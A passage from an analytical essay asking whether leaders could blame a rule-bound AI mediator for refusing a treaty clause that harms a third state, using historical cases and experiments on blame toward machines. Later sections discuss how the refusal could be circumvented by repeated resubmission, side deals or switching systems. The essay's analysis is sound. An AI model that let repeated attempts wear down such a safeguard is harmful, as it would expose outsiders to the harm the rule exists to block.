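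At home, hardliners used the limit against Santos. During an earlier peace process with right-wing paramilitaries, human rights groups demanded strict justice while the government of Álvaro Uribe favoured leniency. Wierda found that these positions reversed in the FARC talks, with conservatives close to Uribe insisting that international standards must apply and leftists and human rights activists arguing for leniency. In October 2016, 50.2 percent of voters rejected the agreement, partly because they opposed impunity for the FARC. Congress approved a revised version after Uribe's party walked out.

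Santos had warned in his speech that making peace was politically damaging, and the ICC's limit didn't make it less so. Hardliners can also use any rule that suits them. If A's opposition disliked the border settlement for other reasons, it could claim that a harmless clause hurt C's fishermen and accuse the leader of violating the mediator's principles.

The paramilitary process is better evidence of whether people accept the excuse when a leader fails to deliver what they wanted. The Constitutional Court made the terms harsher in 2006, and Wierda says that commentators credit the ICC's founding treaty with contributing to stricter standards. Senior paramilitaries didn't blame the judges. They saw the prison terms as a breach of their pact with the government and began to reveal their links with senior politicians. A's leader should expect similar anger if she has privately promised her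 hardliners the river.

The FARC's victims did better than they would have under a full amnesty, though less well than many lawyers had expected. The final agreement set up a truth commission and a special tribunal. Perpetrators who confess early avoid prison but serve five to eight years of restricted movement and work that benefits victims. Those who admit responsibility only during a trial can get five to eight years in prison, and those who never admit it can get fifteen to twenty. Hillebrecht, Huneeus and Borda (2018), in *The Judicialization of Peace*, conclude that international courts gave Colombians a way to reinterpret their obligations, which led to a less punitive peace than most experts had thought possible.

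The victims did not all want the same thing. Five delegations of victims addressed the negotiators in Havana but had no vote. In the referendum, about 96 percent of voters in Bojayá, the site of one of the war's worst massacres, supported the agreement, although the country rejected it as too lenient. Wierda criticises the ICC prosecutor's policy for its assumption that victims' interests generally favour prosecution. People who write a rule to protect outsiders can likewise misjudge what those outsiders want, although A and B could ask C about its water.

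ICC involvement may have affected what the parties agreed to in many cases besides Colombia. Bates studied peace agreements from 2002 to 2019 and found that ICC involvement made commitments to domestic trials more likely. She argues that elites promise trials at home to avoid trials in The Hague. Colombia and Sudan carried out their promises to differing degrees, but elites in both countries were later bound by them. This is good evidence that an outside limit can help absent victims. It is much weaker evidence for political cover, because the negotiators feared prosecution as well as public anger.

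The ICC's earlier experience in Uganda shows how easily a limit can weaken. In 2005, the prosecutor suggested that he could suspend his pursuit of the rebel Lord's Resistance Army in the interests of justice. Wierda says this made the pursuit seem like a tap that someone could turn off rather than an unstoppable train. In 2007, his office announced that it would not treat the interests of peace as the interests of justice, but negotiators agreed that Uganda would ask the Security Council to defer the case anyway. The talks broke down, and observers still disagree about whether the ICC was to blame.

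### Stopping short of Baghdad

In November 1990, after Iraq had invaded Kuwait, the Security Council passed Resolution 678, which authorised states to use all necessary means to enforce Iraq's withdrawal and "to restore international peace and security in the area". An American-led coalition drove Iraq out the following February, and President George H. W. Bush stopped the war after a hundred hours of ground fighting. American officials have often explained that they had no mandate to go on to Baghdad and remove Saddam Hussein.

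The mandate could have served as political cover only if someone was demanding a march on Baghdad, and almost no one with influence was. By the participants' accounts, none of Bush's senior advisers argued for taking the city when they decided to stop. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition forces, said in a television interview a month later that he had recommended continuing, but he was talking about destroying more of the retreating army. About nine in ten Americans approved of Bush's performance at the end of the war, so there was little blame to shift at that point. The demand to take Baghdad grew mainly in later years, when Saddam was still in power.

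Documents from before the war also help test the mandate explanation. National Security Directive 54, which Bush signed on 15 January 1991, set the aims of getting Iraq out of Kuwait, restoring Kuwait's government, protecting Americans and promoting stability in the Gulf. These aims broadly matched the UN resolutions, which supports the view that he intended a limited war from the start. But under the directive, replacing Iraq's leadership would become an explicit American objective if Iraq used chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, supported terrorism against the coalition, or destroyed Kuwait's oil fields.

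Iraq then set fire to hundreds of Kuwaiti oil wells, but Bush still did not send the army to Baghdad. The directive shows that officials were willing to consider going beyond the objective they later described as the limit, and the outcome shows that something other than the directive held them back. They may have intended to pursue the new objective without an invasion, for example by encouraging a coup. Even so, this evidence makes it hard to believe that the mandate alone kept the army out of Baghdad.

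Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, gave a fuller list of reasons in *A World Transformed* (1998). They feared that the United States would have to occupy and rule Iraq, that the Arab members of the coalition would leave, and that the human and political toll would be enormous. They also thought that exceeding the mandate would ruin the precedent they hoped to set for collective responses to aggression. A memoir written seven years later could easily misrepresent their motives, but Dick Cheney, then the defence secretary, had also stressed the danger of more American casualties and of getting bogged down when he defended the decision in 1992. The mandate was probably one of several real reasons, and it was convenient to mention in public because it sounded like a principle.

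The mandate had been more useful as political cover a few weeks earlier, when Bush wanted to start the war. The Senate authorised the war by only 52 to 47, in a resolution that relied on the UN's authorisation. The UN thus helped Bush persuade doubters to fight, before later giving him a reason to stop.

Hardliners could also dispute what the mandate allowed because its wording was loose. In 2003, the United States and Britain cited Resolution 678 as part of their legal case for an invasion that did go to Baghdad. A's leader would have a similar problem if people could dispute what her rule counts as harm to outsiders.

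Iraqi civilians were most obviously at risk, and it is hard to say whether restraint helped them. In February 1991 Bush publicly urged Iraqis to force Saddam aside. When Shia and Kurdish rebels rose up in March, Saddam's forces crushed them, killing tens of thousands and driving more than a million Kurds from their homes. Western troops set up a safe zone in northern Iraq in April. An invasion might also have killed many people, as the later one did. The mandate restricted what foreign armies would do to Iraq, but it did not protect Iraqis from Saddam. Similarly, a restricted mediator can keep a harmful clause out of a treaty but does not protect C from anything A does outside the treaty.

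### Israel holds its fire

In the same war, Iraq fired about forty missiles at Israel, hoping to provoke a counterattack that would split the Arab states from the coalition. Israel had a long-standing doctrine of retaliation, and Defence Minister Moshe Arens, Ariel Sharon and other ministers wanted to strike back. The United States wanted Israel to stay out. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir held back throughout the war.

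The United States refused to give Israel the electronic identification codes and the air corridor that its aircraft would have needed to fly safely among coalition planes. It did not forbid an attack and had no legal authority to do so. Because it only withheld help, this case is in that respect the closest one here to the restricted mediator. Israel could still have attacked, just as A and B could still write the water clause. Arens had the armed forces prepare an operation in western Iraq and went to Washington in February to make his case to Bush.

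The American refusal gave Shamir a practical answer to ministers who wanted to strike at once. But the United States also offered things that an AI mediator could not. It sent Patriot missile batteries with American crews, opened a secure telephone line to the Israeli defence ministry and diverted many aircraft to hunt for missile launchers. After the war, Congress approved $650 million in emergency aid. One can't tell how much of Israel's restraint came from the refusal and how much from these inducements.

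The evidence about Shamir's private wishes is mixed. In his memoir, *Summing Up* (1994), he wrote that asking Israelis to accept restraint was among the decisions that went most against his grain. But he could see that other armies were already destroying much of Iraq's military power. He had also secretly met King Hussein of Jordan in England in early January. Accounts by Efraim Halevy, an Israeli intelligence official who attended, and by the historian Avi Shlaim indicate that Shamir gave Hussein assurances about Jordan's territory and airspace, which Israeli aircraft might have crossed on the way to Iraq.

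Shamir's promise to Hussein, a vulnerable neighbour, gave him a private reason to restrain his hardliners, and in public he could point to the Americans. Of these cases, this is the closest to a leader using an outside limit to spare an outsider. It is still quite different from the river example, because the Americans were protecting their coalition rather than applying a rule about third parties, and the promise was only one of Shamir's motives.

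Shamir's ministers complained about Israel's restraint but did not bring down the government over it. Polls during the war found that most Israelis supported the policy. Shamir could argue that an attack would add little to the coalition's campaign and would damage relations with Washington, so the public may have simply agreed with him rather than excused him. Jordan avoided an air battle over its territory, so at least one group of outsiders benefited because Israel held back.

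### The proposal U Thant never made

In October 1962, the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. On 27 October, Nikita Khrushchev publicly offered to remove them if the United States removed its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. In meetings taped that day, President Kennedy told his advisers that, to any rational person, "it will look like a very fair trade". Several of them objected that Turkey and other members of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) would think the United States was selling them out to protect itself.

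That evening, Robert Kennedy privately assured the Soviet ambassador that the Jupiters would leave Turkey within several months, provided the Soviet Union kept this secret. In a letter made public in 1987, former Secretary of State Dean Rusk revealed that President Kennedy also had a plan in case this failed. Kennedy had asked Rusk to dictate a statement to Andrew Cordier, a former UN official, who would give it to UN Secretary-General U Thant on a further signal. Thant would then propose trading the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba, and Kennedy could have accepted the idea as a response to the UN instead of to Khrushchev.

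Khrushchev accepted the American terms the next day, and the signal never went out. The main evidence for the plan is Rusk's recollection almost 25 years later, and some historians have doubted parts of his account. If Rusk was broadly right, the plan is unusually clear evidence of a leader arranging cover, because the leader wrote the proposal that the outside body was to make. The tapes independently show that Kennedy was willing to make the trade.

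Kennedy had used U Thant in a smaller way two days earlier. Washington privately encouraged U Thant to ask Khrushchev to keep Soviet ships away from the American blockade, and Khrushchev agreed. Khrushchev had already ordered many of the ships to turn back, but the request let him present this as cooperation with the UN. This gives some reason to think that a proposal from U Thant could have helped with the missiles too.

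It is hard to know how critics would have reacted to the larger plan. They would have seen American missiles leaving an allied country because of a Soviet threat, no matter who had proposed the plan. Kennedy clearly thought that such a trade would do political damage at home. In December, a magazine reported that Adlai Stevenson, Kennedy's ambassador to the UN, had favoured giving up the Jupiters. It quoted an official as saying that Stevenson had "wanted a Munich", a reference to the appeasement of Hitler in 1938.

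Kennedy preferred secrecy to political cover. If nobody knows about a concession, a leader has no blame to shift. Secrecy is less useful to A's leader because her hardliners can read the treaty and see that the clause is missing.

The case is also a poor match because the plan was meant to cover a concession, not a refusal. Turkey had no part in the bargain. The Jupiters were vulnerable and nearly obsolete, and American submarines in the Mediterranean took over their role in 1963, so the trade may have done Turkey little military harm. But the Turkish government valued the missiles as a sign of American commitment and had no chance to object. A restricted mediator asked to draft the exchange might have had to treat Turkey as an outsider and decide whether removing the missiles would harm it. The trade greatly benefited the people most at risk, the millions who would have died in a nuclear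 war.

### Why an ally is a different audience

A's leader faces an ally as well as her own hardliners. Glenn Snyder's *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984) describes two dangers for a state in her position. Its ally may fail to support it (abandonment), or may drag it into a conflict over the ally's interests, which it shares only partly or not at all (entrapment). Reducing one danger usually increases the other. If A's leader refuses to help her ally against C, she lowers the risk of entrapment, but the ally may decide she is unreliable and stop its aid.

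The mediator's rule could weaken this connection. If the water clause is unavailable for reasons unrelated to the ally, leaving it out does not show that A cares less about the alliance. This is probably the best argument for using the excuse with an ally. But the excuse works only if the ally believes the leader would otherwise have agreed, and allies are much harder to fool than voters.

A voter learns about the negotiation from speeches and news reports, but an ally has more sources. Its diplomats talk to the leader and her officials, and its intelligence service may eavesdrop on others. The ally may have heard her complain about the clause long before the mediator refused it. It can also ask B what happened in the talks, and it knows that the two governments could have written the clause themselves.

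Voters and allies also punish leaders differently. Voters can remove a leader but have to wait for an election or a crisis. An ally can delay a weapons shipment, stop a loan or withdraw its troops whenever it likes, and can do so privately. The ally cares about whether A will be useful in future, and an excuse that clears the leader of personal blame does not show that it will. If A always uses mediators that rule out the ally's demands, the ally may reasonably look for another partner.

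Research on alliances suggests that power matters more than excuses. In *Warring Friends*, Jeremy Pressman (2008) studied attempts by allies to restrain one another, including cases involving the United States, Britain and Israel. He argues that a stronger state can usually restrain a weaker one if it is willing to use its power to do so. In the river example, the stronger ally is pushing for the clause. If it is willing to use its aid as leverage, the mediator's refusal will not give A's leader another source of money.

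Michael Beckley's *The Myth of Entangling Alliances* (2015) offers more encouraging evidence about refusals. He found at most five cases between 1948 and 2010 in which alliances had dragged the United States into military conflicts. American leaders kept their freedom of action by writing loopholes into treaties, avoiding burdensome commitments and citing the conflicting demands of other allies. This last tactic is close to political cover, since a government that wants to refuse one ally can point to what it owes another. But the United States could disappoint its allies because they needed it more than it needed them, whereas A's leader depends on her ally's money and troops.

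In 1954, France asked the United States for air strikes to save its besieged garrison at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam. The Eisenhower administration replied that it would need approval from Congress, whose leaders wanted Britain to take part. Britain declined, and the United States did not carry out the strikes. The French lost the garrison and were bitter about it, but the alliance survived. Historians still disagree about whether Eisenhower was relieved by these conditions or sincerely hoped to meet them. None of the conditions protected an outsider, but the case shows that an ally can resent a refusal without breaking with the government that made it.

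The excuse is stronger when the ally's leaders need one too. They also have voters and hardliners, and some of them may privately think the water clause is a mistake. They can tell their own public that A tried and that the mediator made it impossible. It does not matter then that they know what A's leader thinks, because the two governments are presenting the excuse together. The ally may also keep sending aid because stopping it would weaken a partner it needs. If it agreed to the restricted mediator before the talks, it will also find it awkward to punish A for following the rules.

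The payoff comparison shows how much the ally's attitude can matter. Suppose that, of the 10 units of punishment for refusing alone, 6 come from A's hardliners and 4 from the ally. If the mediator deflects 20 percent of the hardliners' share and none of the ally's, it removes 1.2 units, so s is 0.12. That is barely above the 0.1 that the leader who would have refused anyway needs to prefer the restricted mediator. If the ally also wants an excuse and withholds half of its punishment, the mediator removes 3.2 units (1.2 + 2) and s rises to 0.32. The mediator is then clearly worthwhile for that leader, but s is still short of the 0.4 needed by the −7 leader, whose choice would change what happens to C.

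In the Cuban missile crisis, Turkey was an ally that might have punished a concession, so Kennedy hid the deal. In Israel's case, the ally set the limit, and the audience was the prime minister's own cabinet. Neither case shows an ally accepting a refusal because of a rule about outsiders.

### The cases compared

The table separates Lomé from Colombia because the limit entered the two sets of talks at different stages. The entries on private wishes are the least certain, since they rely partly on memoirs and later testimony.

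| Case | Demand or pressure | Outside limit | Leader's private wish | Did the audience accept it? | People at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lomé, 1999 | Rebels wanted an amnesty | UN would not recognise it for the gravest crimes | Apparently to grant it and get peace | Not tested; the limit came too late | Some justice, after the war resumed |
| Colombia, 2012–2016 | FARC wanted no prison; hardliners wanted more punishment | ICC and other courts | Flexibility within the limit | FARC partly; hardliners used it against Santos | Truth and trials, often without prison |
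| Baghdad, 1991 | Little demand to go on at the time | Security Council mandate | To stop, for several reasons | Little blame to deflect at first | Mixed; Iraq crushed the uprisings |
| Israel, 1991 | Ministers wanted to retaliate | US withheld codes and an air corridor | Restraint, though reluctantly | Cabinet held; most of the public agreed | Jordan avoided an air battle |
| Cuba, 1962 | Khrushchev wanted the Jupiters removed; advisers feared a backlash from allies | A UN proposal, never used | To make the trade if necessary | Not tested; Kennedy kept the deal secret | Nuclear war avoided; Turkey not consulted |

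## Would the blame move to a machine?

In the historical cases, prosecutors in The Hague, diplomats at the UN or officials in Washington set the outside limits. Audiences knew who these people were and could get angry with them. A's leader would instead be blaming a piece of software. For the excuse to work, her hardliners and her ally would have to see the mediator as the source of the decision, believe that she could not have changed it, and have some respect for the mediator's judgement.

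### How a machine's refusal compares with a court's ruling

Judges publish a court's ruling with their reasons and names, so nobody in A could think that the leader had made it up. An AI mediator would probably refuse the water clause in a private drafting session, and the public would hear about it from the leader, who has an obvious interest in blaming the mediator. The two governments could publish a record of the refusal, but that would make the talks less confidential.

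People might not think that an AI mediator had decided anything. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) found that people saw even basic AI assistants as sharing responsibility with their users, but also strongly perceived them as tools. Philosophers usually set a higher standard. *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) reviews this literature and lists three common conditions for holding an agent responsible: its actions caused the outcome, it chose freely, and it could consider the consequences. Some philosophers add that it must be able to suffer from blame. Kirchkamp and Strobel think that a computer clearly meets only the first condition. Today's systems can discuss consequences far better than those of 2018, but a mediator with a fixed rule would still not choose freely, because its designers took the choice away. Ordinary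 people are only slightly less strict than philosophers. In a 1995 study that Kirchkamp and Strobel cite, 83 percent of computer science students attributed some kind of agency to a computer, such as making decisions, but only 21 percent held it morally responsible for wrongdoing.

A court also makes it easier to believe that the leader couldn't have changed the outcome, because once both states have accepted its jurisdiction, neither can alter the ruling. But most people have seen software behave differently after an update, and A's hardliners may assume that any government negotiating a border has enough influence to get the mediator's settings changed. The mediator's one advantage here is that no one can bribe it or threaten its family.

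Respect is probably the hardest of the three to get. *When Mediators Need Machines (and Vice Versa)* (Hirblinger, 2022) describes a profession that expects good results from eminent people, often current or former statesmen, whose authority rests on charisma and wisdom. Hirblinger reports that peacemakers are commonly averse to the idea of using AI in mediation, and argues that an AI system's output matters little unless the people in the peace process accept it. His impressions come from conversations and workshops in 2020, so attitudes may have softened since. A mediator could also gain respect from an institution's backing. If A's own parliament had approved the rule about outsiders, its hardline members would find the rule harder to ridicule.

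A mediator needs this respect more than a court does, because its refusal isn't binding. If A's hardliners think the refusal was silly, they will ask why the leader didn't have her own lawyers write the clause.

### Experiments with machines as delegates and advisers

Researchers have begun to repeat the experiments on human delegates with machines as the delegates. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, had 149 people at a German university solve ten logic puzzles. Each then chose whether to rely on their own answers or a delegate's. Another participant earned extra money if one of the chosen answers, picked at random, was correct. The delegate was another participant for 76 people and an algorithm for the other 73. The algorithm was programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room.

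The participants whose earnings were at stake then said how much they would add to or take from the decision maker's pay in each possible case, up to 40 units (4 euros). The average was positive in every case, so even decision makers who failed received a small reward.

| Whose answer counted | Average reward after success | Average reward after failure |
|---|---|---|
| The decision maker's, with an algorithm available | 23.78 | 8.53 |
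| The algorithm's | 27.00 | 12.96 |
| The decision maker's, with a human delegate available | 20.28 | 7.29 |
| The human delegate's | 20.94 | 8.26 |

After a failure, people who had relied on the algorithm received 4.43 units more than people who had relied on themselves. With a human delegate, the difference was 0.97 units. Feier and colleagues conclude that decision makers can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to people.

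This would help A's leader, but the evidence is weak. The effect was statistically significant in the algorithm group (p = 0.041) and not in the human group (p = 0.559), but Feier and colleagues do not report a test of whether the two effects differ. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in five. Participants also gave somewhat more to people who used the algorithm successfully, though that difference could be due to chance too. Some of the apparent forgiveness may therefore have been general approval of choosing the algorithm.

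The same figures give a rough value for s, the share of blame that shifts. Someone who relied on their own answers lost 15.25 units by failing instead of succeeding. Someone who relied on the algorithm lost 14.04, which is 8 percent less. Comparing the algorithm's failure with the decision maker's own success gives a loss of 10.82, which is 29 percent less than 15.25. This puts s between 0.08 and 0.29, close to the value of about 0.2 from the surveys on human institutions. But the algorithm's error in this experiment was unintended and benefited nobody. The mediator would refuse the water clause on purpose, and the hardliners might suspect that their leader wanted it to.

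Choosing a machine may also annoy people before anything goes wrong. Kirchkamp and Strobel describe an earlier experiment by Gogoll and Uhl, two of the three researchers behind *Hiding Behind Machines*. Participants could hand a decision that affected someone else either to a person or to an algorithm that copied how people had behaved in the same game. Only about 27 percent chose the algorithm, and impartial observers gave larger rewards for delegating to a person, whatever the outcome. In the payoff comparison, a reaction like this would raise k, what a leader loses by choosing the mediator, and could cancel out a small gain in cover from the machine's refusal.

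The AI mediator is more like an adviser than a delegate, because A's leader still decides what to sign. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) compares decision makers who received advice from a person with those who received it from an AI. When decision makers followed the advice, participants shifted more responsibility to the adviser if the adviser was human, but the source of the advice made no difference to how heavily they punished a selfish decision. If A's hardliners behaved like these participants, they would hold the leader more responsible for following a machine than for following a human envoy, but punish her equally. The AI mediator would then offer about as much cover as a human one, which wasn't much for large concessions.

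Feier and colleagues cite research in which people were less outraged by discrimination when an algorithm was responsible for it. A's leader might benefit from a similar reduction in anger even if nobody blamed the mediator. But Feier and colleagues also cite the worry that people who work with machines become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for failures they could not control. Which happens may depend on whether the public has an obvious person to blame, and a national leader who chose the machine, announced its refusal and signed the treaty is an obvious one.

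### What negotiators and students think

Humanitarian negotiators, who bargain with armed groups and governments for access to people in need, have started to use AI. Ma, Mei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 14 of them for *ChatGPT, Don't Tell Me What to Do*. They then asked 18 others to prepare two anonymised real cases, one with ChatGPT and one with an interface the researchers had built for the purpose. The negotiators felt they had to take full responsibility for whatever they did with AI. One said, "We can't blame the tool if something goes wrong."

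They saw advice from people differently. They thought they could pass on some of the responsibility for a position if it came from a manager with the power to demand it, or from a colleague in the same negotiation. The manager's institutional power seems to matter, as well as the manager being human. A chatbot that a negotiator opens on her own laptop has no such power. An AI mediator that two governments had formally agreed to use would have a little, so it might take more of the blame than ChatGPT could.

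The people behind the mediator might take some of the blame too. A company chose to write the rule about outsiders, or an international body chose to approve it, and punishers in the experiments with human delegates looked for that kind of choice. A's leader might therefore get more cover by saying that the developer refuses to let its system draft such clauses than by saying that the system refused, though her hardliners would still want to know why she had picked that developer.

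Ma and colleagues studied a quite different situation, in which negotiators used AI to summarise documents and prepare options, and the risk was a mistake in its output. The negotiators were also describing their own sense of professional duty. None of them had to explain a refusal to angry voters, and a negotiator who feels fully responsible may still find that the public is more forgiving. One did doubt that governments would be happy to learn that AI was helping to negotiate for them, a problem that would affect a leader.

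*Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (Cheng, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI that mediates, though in a setting even further from statecraft. Twelve university students in Taiwan, in groups of three, played scripted roles in a 15-minute argument over how to spend 10 points on a product pitch. An AI system called Spritz monitored their chat. When it detected a disagreement, it privately asked each student to explain their view, then posted an anonymous summary for the group. Afterwards, in a half-hour workshop, the students discussed what such a system might do in future.

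One student thought people would concede more willingly if an AI asked them to, because it would feel less like pressure from a teammate. But the same student said people in a deadlock could dismiss the AI's judgement by saying it did not understand the situation. Another said an AI should not count as a member of the team because it cannot take responsibility for what it says. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the detachment that makes an AI seem neutral also weakens its authority. The students were imagining a more assertive system than the one they had used, and the researchers analysed only the workshop, so the study does not show whether a team would actually have dismissed the AI.

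If the same thing happened in a negotiation between states, the mediator's neutrality would help most with the negotiators themselves. A's negotiators might drop the water clause more gracefully for a machine than for B's negotiators. The mediator's lack of authority would hurt most with people outside the talks, such as hardliners in the border districts, who could say that a machine knows nothing about their wells.

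### Good mediation is a different skill from taking blame

AI systems may already be better than untrained people at some of a mediator's work. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, September 2026) reports an experiment in which 164 Americans played an online seller in a dispute with a customer over a basketball jersey. GPT-4o played the customer. The two sides argued about a refund, apologies and the bad reviews they had written about each other. An AI mediator based on GPT-5 could intervene in 55 of the disputes, a person recruited online could intervene in 50, and the other 59 had no mediator.

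Before the dispute, the sellers divided 100 points among the issues to show how much each mattered. When a seller cared most about the reviews and the customer cared most about the refund, both could gain from a trade. The AI mediator's advantage in joint value over the human mediators was larger in disputes with more room for such trades, though this result fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). The AI suggested a trade at 38 percent of its opportunities, and the human mediators did so at 7 percent of theirs. Sellers expressed less negative emotion after the AI's messages, but not after the human mediators' messages.

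The AI did not clearly help more people reach an agreement. Someone walked away from 47 percent of the disputes with an AI mediator, 58 percent of those with a human one and 54 percent of those with none, and chance could easily explain these differences. The human mediators were novices, so the comparison is weak evidence about professional diplomats.

Hale and Gratch did not measure blame, and could not have done so in their experiment, because the sellers had no voters, party or ally to face afterwards and the mediator never refused to help with anything. The sellers learned after the dispute which of the other parties had been AI, so it is also unclear how they would have treated a mediator they knew from the start was a machine. Even if a mediator finds a deal that A's leader likes, it may not help her explain that deal at home.

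Skill might still help the leader indirectly, by giving her an innocent reason to choose the restricted mediator. But skill at finding trades can make outsiders worse off when the mediator has no rule to protect them. Hale and Gratch define joint value as the sum of the points scored by the two disputants. Suppose the water clause is worth 5 units to A, and A gets B's consent by giving up land worth 2 units to either state. A gains 3 and B gains 2, so joint value rises by 5. If C loses 20, the sum doesn't include that loss. A more skilled unrestricted mediator is more likely to find this trade, so a leader who wants the clause would give up more by choosing a restricted one.

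### A limit that holds every time

A's leader can blame the mediator's rule only if the mediator applies it consistently. If she tells parliament the clause is unavailable, and an aide to the hardliners then gets the mediator to draft it on the twentieth attempt, he can read the draft aloud in the chamber. She would lose her excuse and look like a liar. Courts don't have this problem, because a state can't submit the same case over and over in an afternoon until it gets a different ruling.

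A small failure rate matters when there are many attempts. If the mediator refuses the clause 99 percent of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that it accepts the clause at least once is 18 percent over 20 attempts and 63 percent over 100. At 99.9 percent, the chance over 100 attempts is still about 10 percent. Real attempts would not be independent, since a wording that works once will probably work again, and hardliners who found one would share it.

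The payoff comparison shows how reliable the mediator would have to be. The −12 leader would refuse the clause anyway. If s is 0.2, p is 10 and k is 1, she is 1 unit better off with the restricted mediator as long as the rule holds throughout the talks. If the rule fails even once, and she then suffers all 10 units of punishment plus another 5 for having misled people, she is 6 units worse off than if she had refused alone. She should choose the restricted mediator only if the rule has more than a six in seven chance (about 86 percent) of holding throughout. With 100 independent attempts, that means a failure rate below about one in 650 per attempt. The penalty of 5 is invented, but any such penalty means that weak cover is worth having only from a very reliable machine.

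The systems in these studies were much less consistent than that. One negotiator interviewed by Ma and colleagues asked ChatGPT to suggest milestones for a project, noted that it might produce two different sets, and wondered how far he should rely on it. In the second part of the study, ChatGPT followed instructions inconsistently and often neglected humanitarian principles. In a hostage case, it gave low priority to rescuing kidnapped aid workers. A general-purpose model instructed to follow certain principles won't necessarily follow them every time, though newer models may do better, and a developer could test one rule far more thoroughly than anyone tested ChatGPT for this work.

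The rule's design would also matter. In Hale and Gratch's experiment, a small model scored each moment of the dispute from 1 to 10 on whether the mediator should step in, and any score above 7 triggered a message. If a mediator scored clauses for harm in the same way, a borderline clause could get a 7 one day and an 8 the next, and A's hardliners would only need to keep trying it until it passed. A narrow rule, such as one against any clause that reduces the flow of a river into a third state, would be easier to apply consistently than a general rule against harm, but it would miss more kinds of harm.

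The mediator could also damage the leader's excuse by refusing harmless clauses. If it refused to draft one about a fish hatchery, hardliners could argue that it refuses things at random, and that its refusal of the water clause was a malfunction their leader should have had fixed.

### When the machine is an excuse for harm

Leaders can also use machines to escape blame for hurting people, and critics of military AI argue that states already do. Radeljić (2026), in *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza*, argues that AI targeting systems allow Israel to deny intent, shift blame onto machines and present mass casualties as the tragic result of algorithmic error. Responsibility spreads across designers, data engineers, military controllers and politicians until nobody is fully responsible for the decision. Israel rejects the accusation of genocide. Radeljić's argument is about how the excuse works,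 and he does not measure whether anyone blames Israeli leaders less because of the software. He describes an attempt to get political cover, and the only large difference from the river example is that the machine helps cause the harm instead of refusing to.

Experiments give some support to the idea that sharing a selfish decision with a machine eases the conscience. Kirchkamp and Strobel ran a game with 399 participants in Jena. Decision makers could choose an equal division, which gave everyone 5 units, or an unequal one, which gave each decision maker 6 and the recipient 1. Some decided alone. Others decided with another person or a computer, and the unequal division took effect only if both chose it. They rated how responsible they felt for the outcome from 0 to 100. Compared with deciding alone, sharing the decision lowered the average rating by 14 points when the partner was a person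 and by about 16 when it was a computer. The difference between the two kinds of partner was well within chance.

People felt less responsible but did not choose the unequal division significantly more often. Kirchkamp and Strobel also measured what the decision makers felt, and a leader's public may judge her quite differently than she judges herself. Still, if a leader felt less responsible for cutting off C's water because a machine had drafted the clause, she would have one less reason to refuse it.

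Some people will spend extra time to involve a machine in a decision. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, participants divided 10 dollars between themselves and someone else, and could involve ChatGPT in the decision if they spent much longer on the experiment. About 35 percent did so, and they transferred significantly less than other participants. This doesn't show that the AI made them less generous, because people who already wanted to keep the money may have been more likely to involve it. But it does suggest that they expected to gain something by involving it. Participants in *Hiding Behind Machines* did not delegate significantly more often to the algorithm than to a person, though they had no selfish motive to hide.

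The excuse may well work better for harm than for restraint, although no study here tests this directly. When a government harms foreigners and blames a machine, its supporters are often glad to believe it because that spares them guilt. When A's leader blames a machine for the missing water clause, she has to convince people who lost something they wanted, and they have good reason to doubt her. Kirchkamp and Strobel's review of earlier research finds that people use situational excuses in self-serving ways, which supports the claim about the government's supporters.

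An unrestricted mediator could therefore give A's leader cover for accepting the clause. She could tell foreign critics that a neutral system had proposed the diversion as the most efficient use of the river. A restricted mediator would refuse to draft that clause, but it could still give her cover for harm it failed to detect. Suppose A's hardliners replaced the diversion with deep wells that would slowly drain the groundwater feeding C's river, and the mediator drafted the new clause without detecting the effect on C. The leader could then say that a system designed to protect outsiders had approved the text. C would find it harder to win sympathy than if A and B had written the clause themselves.

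## How can hardliners and allies get round the refusal?

A's hardliners can press their leader to agree the water clause with B in a side deal, to use a different AI system, or to have the mediator's rule changed. They can also attack the mediator as biased or foreign, so that ignoring it looks patriotic. A's ally can use its own money and diplomats to push for the same things. Any of these can hurt the leader even if nobody carries it out, because once her coalition knows of another way to get the clause, she has to explain why she didn't take it.

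### Writing the clause without the mediator

The two governments could sign the mediator's text and put the water clause in a separate document. Hardliners can tell A's leader to have her foreign ministry's lawyers draft that document instead, and the mediator has no power to stop her. Sierra Leone's government similarly granted the rebels an amnesty at Lomé despite the UN's reservation.

What A has to give up depends mostly on B, which would want something for its consent, such as a few kilometres of land. A would also have to carry out the diversion without the mediator's help. Neither looks prohibitive for a state. C's reaction could be a bigger problem, because a published side deal gives C a signed document to show to donors, courts and its own allies. A secret deal postpones this until the river drops, but it is less useful to the hardliners. Their leaders might be content with a private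 letter, but it wouldn't satisfy followers who didn't know about it.

A can't sign a side deal alone, so B's leader is the best protection against one. If he says his government won't sign anything about the border that hasn't gone through the mediator, A's leader can again say truthfully that she can't get the clause. He has some reason to help her, because he may want the same favour when his own hardliners ask to push refugees into the fourth state. But A may be offering him land in return for signing. If both states promised at the start of the talks to make no agreement about the border outside the mediation, he would find it harder to accept such an offer later.

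Publicity rules help a little too. UN members are supposed to register their treaties, and a state can't invoke an unregistered one before the ICJ or any other UN body. So A would find a secret water treaty hard to enforce if B changed its mind.

### Switching to a less demanding mediator

We can only speculate about how leaders would bargain through AI systems far more capable than today's, but greater capability doesn't obviously make one system's limits harder to escape. If the system won't bargain over the river, the leaders can negotiate directly or use another system that will. To rule this out, a country would have to commit to making no such deals, whoever or whatever negotiates them, which is a much broader restriction than a rule built into one product.

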